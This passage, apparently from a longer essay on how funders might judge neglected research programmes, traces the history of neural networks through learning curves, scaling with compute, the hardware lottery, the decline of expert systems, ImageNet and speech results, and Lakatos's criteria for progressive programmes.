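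A research programme can stop even after it has produced a good product. AT&T broke itself up in 1996, and by LeCun's account this ended the check-reading project just as the machines were reaching banks. The engineers who had turned the research into products went to one company, the researchers stayed with another, and the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where he says nobody knew what such a network was. LeCun worked on compressing scanned documents for about five years and returned to neural networks in 2002. Someone who saw him leave the subject in 1996 could easily have taken it as a judgement on the science, though much of the cause was the breakup.

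Working applications are most useful as evidence against claims that something cannot be done. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported that local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, though they called the reason "somewhat of a theoretical mystery". They were equally puzzled that networks with so many adjustable weights did well on new images instead of just memorising the old ones. Banks could buy check readers that worked before anyone had solved either puzzle. A funder in 1998 could therefore discount the claim that such networks were untrainable, but had little evidence that they would ever overtake support vector machines on photographs or speech.

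## Whether performance improves as inputs get cheaper

One sign of a promising research programme is that it lacks an input whose price is falling fast, and its results improve measurably as it gets more of that input. An outsider can look for this sign in any programme. Le Cun and colleagues relied on it when they forecast that neural networks would pull further ahead as databases grew.

A programme's performance must improve with more of some input, and that input must be getting cheaper. Computing power was getting cheaper for every AI programme of the period, including those that failed, so the falling price alone is almost no help in predicting which would succeed. A faster computer does not help a single-layer perceptron learn "exclusive or", for example. A system of hand-written rules may improve as experts add rules, but the experts' time does not get cheaper.

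Price trends are public, so an observer can easily check whether inputs are getting cheaper. To check whether performance improves with more inputs, the observer needs a learning curve. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs published a way to extend such a curve beyond the amount of data already used.

### Forecasting from small samples

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (*Learning Curves*, 1993) wanted to save computer time for laboratories that had too much data and too many candidate designs to train every design on all the data. Training them all on a small sample and keeping the best works only if the ranking stays the same as the sample grows. Cortes and colleagues drew three curves for which the ranking changes. In their example, the best design at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice if the full database has more than 15,000.

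Their own method uses two error rates. Test error is the error on new examples, and it usually falls as the number of training examples $l$ grows. Training error is the error on the examples the system learned from. It usually rises, because a system can memorise a few examples more easily than many. The method assumes that the two approach the same value $a$ at the same rate:

$$E_{\text{test}} = a + \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = a - \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}}.$$

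Here $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, $b$ sets how far above it the test error starts, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the distance shrinks. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$E_{\text{test}} + E_{\text{train}} = 2a, \qquad E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} = \frac{2b}{l^{\alpha}}.$$

On logarithmic axes the sum is a horizontal line, and the difference is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The procedure has four steps:

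1. Train the system on several samples of medium size and measure both errors each time.
2. Plot the logarithms of the sum and the difference against the logarithm of $l$.
3. Fit the two straight lines and read off $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$.
4. Put the size of the full database into the formula for test error.

If the points do not fall on straight lines, the formula does not fit and the forecast is unsafe.

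An invented example shows how the method works. Let $a = 0.02$, $b = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Training examples | Training error | Test error | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2,500 | 1% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95% | 2.05% | 4% | 0.1% |

A researcher with only 2,500 examples can measure the first two rows. The sum is 4% both times, so $a$ must be 2%. The difference halves when the sample quadruples, so $\alpha$ must be 0.5. The researcher can then forecast the 2.5% in the third row. If a rival method has a 2.8% error rate however much data it gets, it leads at 2,500 examples, loses its lead at about 3,900 and is clearly behind at 10,000. A funder who compared the two at 2,500 would back the wrong one. The formula can also count against a programme. If the rival's error rate were 1.9%, the first method could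 never catch up, because more data can't bring its error rate below 2%.

Cortes and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simple linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They used samples of up to 2,560 digits to predict its errors with samples of up to 15,360, and the predictions were very close. They then applied the procedure to LeNet, the group's convolutional network, and to a new version with more feature detectors. Training on 12,000 digits made it obvious that the new network would do better when trained on the full 60,000, but they wanted to know how much better before spending three weeks training it. They predicted from three data points that it would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

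This was a numerical forecast that the result could have contradicted. But it extrapolated only fivefold, from 12,000 examples to 60,000, and Hinton later estimated that 1990s datasets were hundreds of times too small. The test also compared two versions of LeNet, so it could help the group choose its next network but could not help a funder decide whether to prefer neural networks to support vector machines.

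### Curves that cross and curves that bend

The learning curves of two methods often cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets, in which the curves crossed on 15. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with small samples, and decision trees did better with large ones. A flexible method that does worse on small samples may therefore only need more data.

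The power-law formula is less certain. In one study of 121 datasets that Viering and Loog discuss, a power law gave the best fit on 13 and an exponential curve on 64. Several other studies favour the power law, but Viering and Loog consider it only a good candidate for deep networks. An exponential curve levels off much sooner, so someone who wrongly assumes a power law will predict gains that never come. Some methods even get worse over part of the range as they receive more data.

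*Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, also warned at the time that methods of choosing between models are likely to perform poorly if they assume that learning curves are smooth. Müller and colleagues used a supercomputer to train small networks on up to 32,768 artificial examples. In a network with 108 adjustable values, the error fell slowly until there were about 400 examples, and then much faster. The hidden neurons were largely interchangeable below that point, and took on separate roles only with more data. A forecast based on fewer than 400 examples would have been too pessimistic.

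If error is still falling as data is added, that is decent evidence that a few times more data will help. A plateau is weaker evidence of a dead end, because error may start to fall quickly only with more data than anyone has collected.

### What researchers knew about scale at the time

Martin and Pittman already had evidence in 1989 that data mattered more than design. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, they trained networks on digits from real bank checks, using between 100 and 35,200 examples. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of examples but hardly depended on the size of the network, which they varied from about 18,600 to 142,000 adjustable values. They advised developers with limited resources to collect more examples before experimenting with designs.

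Martin and Pittman also found that they needed far less data than theory predicted. One well-known estimate implied that their largest networks would need about a million examples to get the error down to 10%, but about 5,000 were enough. With the largest training set, the error was 4%, against 3.4% for a person who read the same badly cut images. Accuracy that close to a person's was useful for reading checks, but it left little room for more data to improve the results on this task.

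Le Cun's group at Bell Labs began with 1,200 digits written by 12 friends, which soon proved too easy. They moved on to zip code digits, but recalled in 1995 that they had been "starved for training data". MNIST's 60,000 digits let them use larger networks. LeNet 1 had about 3,000 adjustable values, took three days to train and misread 1.7% of the test digits. LeNet 4 had about 17,000, took 14 days and misread 1.1%. LeNet 5 had 60,000, took 20 days and, with distorted copies added to its training data, misread 0.9%. They wrote that five years earlier LeNet 5 would have needed several months of training and more data than they had, so nobody had considered it.

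These results satisfied both conditions for digits, but they did not show that networks would gain more than support vector machines from cheaper inputs. Le Cun and colleagues gave only one error rate for the support vector machine, at the full 60,000 examples, so readers cannot compare its learning curve with LeNet's. The support vector machine took ten days to train, and faster computers would help it too.

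Speech researchers found the same pattern at the end of the decade, when most machine learning researchers had moved on from neural networks. Ellis and Morgan, in *Size matters*, trained large networks to recognise speech sounds in news broadcasts. Results improved when they enlarged the training set and the network together. Their networks had only one hidden layer, so the study didn't show whether deeper networks would do better.

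### How long the wait would be

Hinton said in a 2012 lecture that the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every $T$ years, the time needed to close a gap of size $G$ is

$$t = T \log_2 G.$$

A thousandfold gap takes almost exactly ten doublings.

| Size of the gap | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
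|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 times | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 years | 40 years |

A thousandfold gap in 1995 would have closed between 2010 and 2015, and neural networks won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Hinton estimated the gap after that win, which weakens this match as evidence. By his other estimate, a factor of millions in 1986, the gap would not have closed before 2016.

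An observer in 1995 knew roughly how fast prices were falling but had no good way to find $G$. The DARPA panels had expected adequate chips within five or six years, which implies a gap of about ten at these rates. A funder who believed them would have expected success by the mid-1990s and, when it did not come, could reasonably have given up on a sound programme because the panels had underestimated the gap.

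A learning curve can give the size of the gap only if the programme is already making measurable progress on the task. In the invented example, reaching an error of 2.1% takes 250,000 examples, a hundred times as many as 2,500. Researchers in 1995 could have done this calculation for recognising digits, where they had little left to gain, but nobody had the data to draw a useful curve for recognising thousands of kinds of object in photographs.

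The arithmetic also covers only computing power. Labelled data had no comparable price trend, and researchers could not collect millions of labelled photographs until the late 2000s. Besides scarce inputs, Hinton blamed a fault in the method that cheaper inputs would not have fixed. Researchers usually started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the gradients shrank to almost nothing before they reached the early layers.

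### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

No one directly tested whether a faulty method or too little computing power was holding back ordinary deep networks until 2010. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks really fail when trained by backpropagation or "just need more training time". Until then, other researchers had avoided the problem by using convolutional designs or by first training each layer separately without labels.

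The group trained five ordinary networks on MNIST without either technique, using a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than a standard processor. Before each pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 digits, so a network was rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. The group thus used computing power to make up for a shortage of labelled data.

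| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 108 | 0.44% |

The best network made 35 mistakes on 10,000 images. The previous record, set by a more complicated method, was 39, and a difference of four images could easily be luck. More importantly, the simplest kind of network had caught up with the elaborate ones. In LeCun's 1998 comparison, an ordinary network had an error rate of 4.7%. Training the best of the five networks on a standard processor would have taken about six months. The group made training forty times faster by switching to a different kind of chip. At the doubling rates above, a speed-up that large would otherwise have taken eight to eleven years.

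The experiment had limits. The nine-layer network did worse than the five-layer one, which had more weights, so extra layers alone were not enough. The distortions also drew on human knowledge of handwriting, since one of them imitated the tremor of hand muscles. And MNIST was an easy task by 2010. But anyone who read the paper that March learned, more than two years before the ImageNet result, that a lack of computing power explained much of what had looked like a fault in deep networks. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), improved on the result by combining several networks.

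Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. They estimated that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold gap would close in 10 to 15 years.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, because much more of it arrives only after a typical project has ended. Building in knowledge gives quick gains, but they later level off.

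Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, starting with a DARPA competition in the 1970s. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get.

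The cases in "The Bitter Lesson" are selected by outcome, which makes the essay less useful as a guide for funders. Sutton lists contests that the more computing-intensive method won, but he doesn't count general methods that received far more computing power and still failed, so his cases don't yield a likelihood ratio. The lesson also doesn't help funders predict when a method will win. Someone who had applied it to chess and Go at the same time would have waited two decades longer to be proved right about Go.

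Convolutional networks also complicate the lesson, because they build in the assumption that the same feature can appear anywhere in an image. Sutton accepts this as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep. LeNet-5 made far fewer errors than an ordinary network in the 1998 comparison. Some built-in knowledge was useful while computing power was scarce, and without it neural networks might not have led to a product that banks would buy.

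### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats computing power as a single commodity that gets cheaper for everyone. Hooker disputes this in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The standard processors of the 1990s worked through complex instructions one after another, and all their data had to pass through a single channel to memory. Neural networks need many simple multiplications done at once. Graphics chips are good at this, but manufacturers had developed them for video games and animation, and Hooker calls their later use for neural networks a fluke. She notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

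Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks would need machines that did many things in parallel. But the attempts to build such machines were expensive and had no mass market, and several of the machines suited the dominant approach's logic programming better than neural networks. An observer could still have known what kind of hardware neural networks needed, even without guessing that computer games would pay for it.

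The relevant price is that of the operations a programme uses. Hooker estimates that microprocessors improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, a doubling roughly every three years. The same gain would take 15 years if performance doubled every 18 months. She concedes that it is difficult to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which makes her thesis hard to test.

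Neglected programmes may now find it harder to get suitable hardware, because manufacturers design chips specifically for mainstream neural networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on standard processors but very slowly on chips built for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer networks behind most language models. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available. A funder can check whether a programme's members are doing this or only hoping that suitable hardware will become available.

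### Needing more computing power as an excuse

Supporters of any failing programme can say that it will work on a bigger computer. If they would say so whether or not it was true, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. Hinton turned out to be largely right about neural networks, but in 1995 the claim alone would have been no stronger evidence from him than from the leader of a programme that later failed.

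The claim starts to count as evidence when supporters say which input they need, how much of it, and what result it will produce. Cortes and colleagues did this by predicting the new network's error at 60,000 examples before training it. An error close to the old network's would have proved them wrong. Their formula also lets supporters state the limit $a$ in advance. If the fitted limit is higher than the error a rival has already reached, more data will not make the design competitive.

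A learning curve describes a single design, so when a network approaches its limit, its supporters can say that a larger network would have a lower one. This was a fair answer at Bell Labs, where LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 did improve on LeNet 1, but supporters of a failing programme can repeat it indefinitely. Researchers can test it by also varying the size of the network, over the range they can already afford, and seeing whether the limit falls. Cireşan and colleagues did this with their first four networks, and each was better than the one before. If a programme's supporters can't show any such improvement between a small version and one ten times larger, they have a weak case for building one a thousand times larger.

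A funder could have afforded this test in 1995, because Bell Labs had the data, LeNet and the support vector machine in one department. The funder could have asked for the learning curves of both methods at 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and for a written forecast of their errors on the next, larger database. Jackel and Vapnik had co-published the method for making such forecasts two years earlier, but the bets they made were on other questions.

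## Whether the dominant approach is failing, and why

Even when the dominant approach has stalled, that is little evidence about which rival will succeed, though people often defend a neglected programme by claiming such a stall.

Suppose that exactly one approach will eventually solve a problem, and that an observer gives the dominant approach a 60% chance of being the one. The other 40% covers neural networks, other known rivals and ideas that nobody has had yet. If the dominant approach then proves hopeless and the observer learns nothing else, every alternative gains in the same proportion:

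$$P(R\mid D\text{ fails})=\frac{P(R)}{1-P(D)},$$

where $D$ is the dominant approach and $R$ is any alternative. Now suppose the observer also learns why it failed, and judges that this cause was three times as likely if neural networks are the right approach as if something else is. These invented figures show the effect:

| Approach | At first | After the failure | After learning the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
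| Dominant approach | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural networks | 5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Other known rivals | 15% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Ideas nobody has had yet | 20% | 50% | 40% |

Given only the failure, neural networks have a one in eight chance, still a third of the other known rivals' combined chance. They become more likely relative to those rivals only if the failure has a cause that their design avoids and the rivals' designs do not.

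### Expert systems in the late 1980s

The dominant approach to AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies a large set of if-then rules taken from human specialists. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) granted that these programs often performed impressively in their own domains, but he called them "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned. MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial diseases, did not include the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow and reproduce.

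Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to configure its computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Few projects got far enough to have this problem. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its program as one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation.

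An observer in 1988 therefore had good evidence that expert systems were in trouble, but could explain the trouble in at least three ways. DEC blamed the rule language. McCarthy blamed a lack of common sense, which the builders of Cyc set out to supply by hand. A third possible explanation was that people cannot write and maintain enough rules, so machines must learn from data. Only the third favoured neural networks, and it gave equal support to decision trees, IBM's statistical models of language and every other learning method. Learning did not clearly fix brittleness either, since a network trained on digits cannot read letters until someone collects and labels examples of letters.

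Researchers did not agree on a successor to expert systems. The historian's column in Communications of the ACM describes interest spreading to robots that react directly to their surroundings, Bayesian networks (a type of probabilistic model) and genetic algorithms (which repeatedly recombine the better of many trial solutions). A 1996 textbook listed three main approaches to AI: rule-based systems, neural networks and "artificial life", a broad category that included genetic algorithms and reactive robots. Artificial life did not last as a unifying field, although the failure of expert systems had supported it as strongly as it supported neural networks.

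### Rivals that worked in the late 1990s

Ten years later the dominant methods were doing well, which counted against neural networks. Support vector machines had almost caught up with convolutional networks on handwritten digits. The website A History of AI attributes their popularity to their mathematical guarantees about performance on new data and their ability to work with few examples.

The standard tool in speech recognition was the hidden Markov model. It treats an utterance as a series of hidden states, roughly pieces of speech sounds, and searches for the series that best explains the recording. A second component, the Gaussian mixture model, scores how well each short slice of sound fits each state. In 1984 IBM's statistical system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, but each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. By the end of the 1990s,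 home computers could transcribe continuous speech.

Researchers had tried using neural networks with one hidden layer to do the scoring. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that the gains were too small to challenge the mixture models, and that the networks' main practical use was to supply the older systems with extra features. They still called mixture models "so successful that it is difficult for any new method to outperform them".

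A dominant approach can look healthy because its field mostly tests it on problems it handles well. This is partly why an observer in 1998 who judged neural networks by whether the dominant approach was failing would have reasonably but wrongly rated them poorly. The digits in the MNIST database are centred and similar in size, which suits any method that compares whole images.

### The argument against fixed features

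Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, gave a reason to expect support vector machines to fail on harder problems. Such a machine computes its output for an image $x$ as

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i),$$

where $K(x,x_i)$ is the fixed similarity score between $x$ and training image $x_i$, and training sets only $b$ and the weights $\alpha_i$. With the popular Gaussian version of $K$, two images count as similar only if their pixels nearly match, so the machine is in effect comparing the new image with stored templates.

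Templates work badly when objects move. A capital U and an O in the same place share more pixels than two U's a few pixels apart. The machine therefore needs separate templates for different positions, sizes, angles and lighting. If each of three properties can take ten values, one shape needs 1,000 templates, and a fourth such property makes it 10,000. Bengio and LeCun concluded that a machine should learn its features in several layers, so that later layers can reuse features from earlier ones.

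They illustrated the value of layers with parity, a function that gives 1 when an odd number of its $N$ inputs are 1. A chain of $N-1$ exclusive-or gates computes it, but a two-layer logical formula has to list all $2^{N-1}$ input patterns with an odd number of 1s. For 20 inputs, the chain needs 19 gates and the formula lists 524,288 patterns. The computer scientist Johan Håstad had proved a more general result in 1987, that for any fixed number of layers, some functions need exponentially many components but far fewer with one more layer.

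The mathematics did not settle the matter, because Håstad's theorem proves that such functions exist but not that recognising a chair is one of them. Parity is also a weaker example than it looks. Bengio and LeCun show that a Gaussian support vector machine needs exponentially many terms to compute it, but they also describe a neural network with one hidden layer that needs only $N+1$ threshold units. Alternating weights of $+1$ and $-1$ are enough for this network, although Bengio and LeCun think its weights must span an exponentially large range.

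Their experiments were more persuasive. They used NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. The programs trained on 25 toys and had to classify the other 25. In a harder version, the toys varied in position, size and angle against cluttered backgrounds, and some images contained no toy.

| Method | Error, plain background | Error, cluttered background |
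|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on raw pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network, best result | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Support vector machine on the network's features | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Clutter nearly quadrupled the support vector machine's error but barely affected the network's. The last row shows what happened when Bengio and LeCun replaced a trained network's last layer with a support vector machine. This combination did best, so the fault lay in comparing raw pixels, not in how support vector machines separate classes.

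The test was not entirely fair to the dominant approach. LeCun and colleagues had built NORB, and had deliberately made colour and texture useless as clues. In practice, people usually gave support vector machines features that experts had designed for the task. Bengio and LeCun knew this, and objected that someone would have to repeat the design work for every new task. The NORB figures do not test that objection, which is about how much human work the approach needs.

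The argument was public well before 2012. LeCun (2006), in slides dated 16 August, claimed that deep networks with some built-in structure beat support vector machines and similar methods at recognising handwriting and objects and at detecting faces. In *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, Bengio (2007) taught a summer school what was "wrong with shallow architectures". His talk abstract *On the Challenge of Learning Abstractions* extends the criticism to decision trees and to neural networks with one hidden layer. Bengio and LeCun also credit a 2002 discussion by Paul Utgoff and David Stracuzzi, and compare their results to Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof. So the argument was not invented to explain the later success, although its main advocates had staked their careers on neural networks.

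### Speech and images from 2009 to 2012

Deep networks began to do well on a small speech benchmark in 2009. Research groups then replaced the mixture model in larger systems with deep networks but kept the hidden Markov model. Hinton and colleagues collected the results, reporting the percentage of words each system got wrong, or the percentage of sentences for Bing.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Mixture model | Deep network |
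|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

Google's mixture model was trained on more speech than the network. The error fell by a third on Switchboard, which was both the headline result and the most favourable one, but by only 7% on broadcast news. These figures show how much better the networks were at one date, but not whether progress with mixture models had already stalled.

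Networks kept improving after the switch. On a second Switchboard test, the error rate was 23.6% with the mixture model and 16.1% with the deep network. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), at Microsoft, reduced it to 6.3%. Shortly afterwards, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) put the human error rate at about 5.9% and reported a system with a slightly lower one.

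The evidence for images comes from the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the 2011 result, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the others.

| Year | Winning method | Error |
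|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Deep convolutional network (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2014 | Deep convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Deep convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | Deep convolutional network | 2.25% |

The older methods made no visible progress between the 2011 and 2012 ImageNet contests. Oxford's 2012 entry got 27.0% of images wrong, which was worse than the previous year's winner, while a trained person gets about 5% wrong. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, beat the 2012 runner-up by about ten points. It was the only deep network entered that year, and nobody had entered one in the contest's first two years, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

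Before the 2012 result, however, an observer had only two winning scores to compare. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, saw "only incremental gains" in them and began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for most algorithms. That possibility was no reason to prefer any particular rival approach. To conclude that neural networks were the one to back, the observer also needed the argument about fixed features.

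A correct diagnosis of why the dominant approach is failing does not show that a rival is ready. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable values, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Networks that learned their features instead of using fixed ones had existed since 1989, but the resources they needed to work on photographs came later.

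### Kuhn's anomalies

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how a dominant approach loses support. In Kuhn's account, scientists normally work within an accepted framework and treat its failures as puzzles to solve. If important anomalies, meaning results the framework led them not to expect, resist repeated attempts to explain them, some scientists lose confidence and try alternatives. Most abandon the old framework only when they have another to adopt. Computer vision fits this last part of the account. AlexNet, a deep network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks.

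The standard objection to treating anomalies as a sign of failure is that every framework always has some, as Kuhn accepted. If so, unsolved problems are about as common in approaches with a long future as in those about to collapse, so their presence alone is little evidence of failure (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

A minor anomaly can look much like one that overturns a theory, as two cases from astronomy show. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, so they proposed another unseen planet. They never found one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Looking for an unseen planet was reasonable in both cases, given what astronomers knew at the time.

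### Telling a slowdown from a structural limit

A slowdown is temporary if researchers can end it with more inputs or with changes that keep the core idea, and structural if the core idea itself causes it. One way to tell which it is is to give the dominant approach more inputs and measure the improvement. On Switchboard, a mixture model trained on 2,000 hours of speech, with several other refinements, had an error rate of 18.6%, almost the same as the deep network's 18.5% with 309 hours. The older approach had not reached a fixed limit by 2012, but it needed more than six times as much data to get a similar result. A structural limit can therefore first appear as progress taking more and more data or work, as it did when DEC had to revise half of XCON's rules every year.

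A more direct test is to change only the part suspected of causing the failure. Microsoft's researchers did this by comparing two networks on Switchboard, each with about 45 million weights. The one with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 25.7%, and the one with seven had 19.6%. The deep network also had a special procedure for setting its starting weights, but that reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. Most of the gain therefore came from depth, as the argument against shallow methods predicted. Without the neighbouring slices of sound as input, the shallow network's error rate was 29.4%, worse than the mixture model's 27.4%, which helps to explain why shallow networks did not replace mixture models in the 1990s.

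Whether a limit matters depends on the goal. Comparing templates worked well enough for centred digits, so a bank in 1998 had no reason to reject support vector machines. The weakness became obvious only when objects varied in position and backgrounds were cluttered, as in ordinary photographs. A funder who suspects a structural limit should test the dominant approach on tasks like those the field ultimately wants to solve, because the approach may have gained its reputation on the standard benchmarks.

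## Whether the programme predicts new results

Every programme has unsolved problems, so a list of them is a poor guide to its future. Imre Lakatos accepted this and proposed judging a programme by whether it keeps predicting unexpected results that turn out to be true. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) calls a programme that does this progressive and one that only explains known results degenerating.

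Lakatos contrasts Newton's theory with Marxism. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back as predicted after both men were dead. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained the failed prediction afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos was a former Stalinist who wanted a criterion that would put Soviet Marxism outside science. He knew some of the verdicts he wanted before he had the criterion, so his own examples are weak evidence that it works.

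### The hard core and the protective belt

A programme in Lakatos's sense has a hard core of ideas that its members have decided not to give up. The hard core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. The core is surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that members may change, for example about how the atmosphere bends starlight or how many planets there are. When an observation contradicts the theory, members conclude that something in the belt is wrong, not the core.

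Members also have what Lakatos calls a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave all the bodies a size, and finally let the planets pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false, and he moved from one to the next mostly for theoretical reasons, before he looked closely at the data.

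For neural networks, the core is arguably that a machine should learn its own features by adjusting weighted connections in several layers. The belt then includes the number of layers, the starting weights, and estimates of how much data and computing power a network needs.

Lakatos judges a research programme as a series of versions, each made by changing the protective belt. The series shows theoretical progress if each version keeps what the last one got right and predicts something unexpected. It shows empirical progress if experiments confirm some of these unexpected predictions. Anyone can check for theoretical progress at once by working out what the new version implies. Confirmation may take decades, so Lakatos requires it only now and then.

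Some changes do nothing except save the theory. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits, gave a formula for the light from two-atom molecules. Measurements contradicted the formula, so Bohr's followers replaced the term $m^2$ with $m(m+1)$. The new formula fitted the data, but nothing in the theory had led them to expect it. Lakatos lists three ways in which a change can be a mere rescue:

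- It leads to no new prediction.
- It leads to new predictions, but nobody has confirmed any of them.
- It leads to a confirmed prediction but does not belong to the programme's plan, so the theory becomes a patchwork.

### What counts as new

Lakatos at first counted a fact as new if earlier knowledge made it improbable or ruled it out, so another white swan would not count as new for someone who already believed all swans are white.

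Bohr's success with hydrogen did not fit this definition well. Johann Balmer had published a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen light in 1885, and Bohr derived it from his theory in 1913. Lakatos argued that Bohr had predicted something about the energies of electron orbits, which physicists could recognise as a new fact only after his theory had succeeded in other ways. This argument gives Bohr fair credit, but it does not help a funder who has to decide before the theory has succeeded.

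Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos in London, proposed a better definition of a new fact in 1973, and Lakatos adopted it. By this definition, a fact is new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if it was already known. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but on Zahar's account Einstein did not design his theory of gravity to fit it, so explaining it counts in the theory's favour.

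To apply Zahar's definition, an outsider has to know how the theory's inventors built it. Machine learning researchers have a practical solution: they keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those. This test becomes less reliable with reuse. If researchers try hundreds of designs on the same 10,000 test digits and keep the best, they have used the test digits to choose the design. A good result on a task that nobody used while developing the method is therefore better evidence than another record on a familiar benchmark.

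### The record of neural networks

The table gives the main predictions about neural networks from three periods, made by their supporters or, in two cases, by DARPA and its review panels.

| Period | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1992 | Networks with hidden layers can learn useful features for themselves | Confirmed on family trees, zip code digits and driving |
| 1986–1992 | Chips will process a trillion connections a second by about 1994 | Missed |
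| 1986–1992 | Networks will be complex enough to watch battlefields by 1994 | Missed |
| 1993–2005 | A larger LeNet will make less than half as many errors as the old one on 60,000 digits | Confirmed |
| 1993–2005 | A mathematical theory of large networks will exist by 2000 | Missed |
| 1993–2005 | Networks will pull further ahead of their rivals as databases grow | Still open in 2005 |
| 2006–2012 | Deep networks will beat fixed features on objects that vary in position and background | Confirmed on ImageNet in 2012 |
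| 2006–2012 | Ordinary deep networks may fail only for lack of training time | Confirmed on digits in 2010 |

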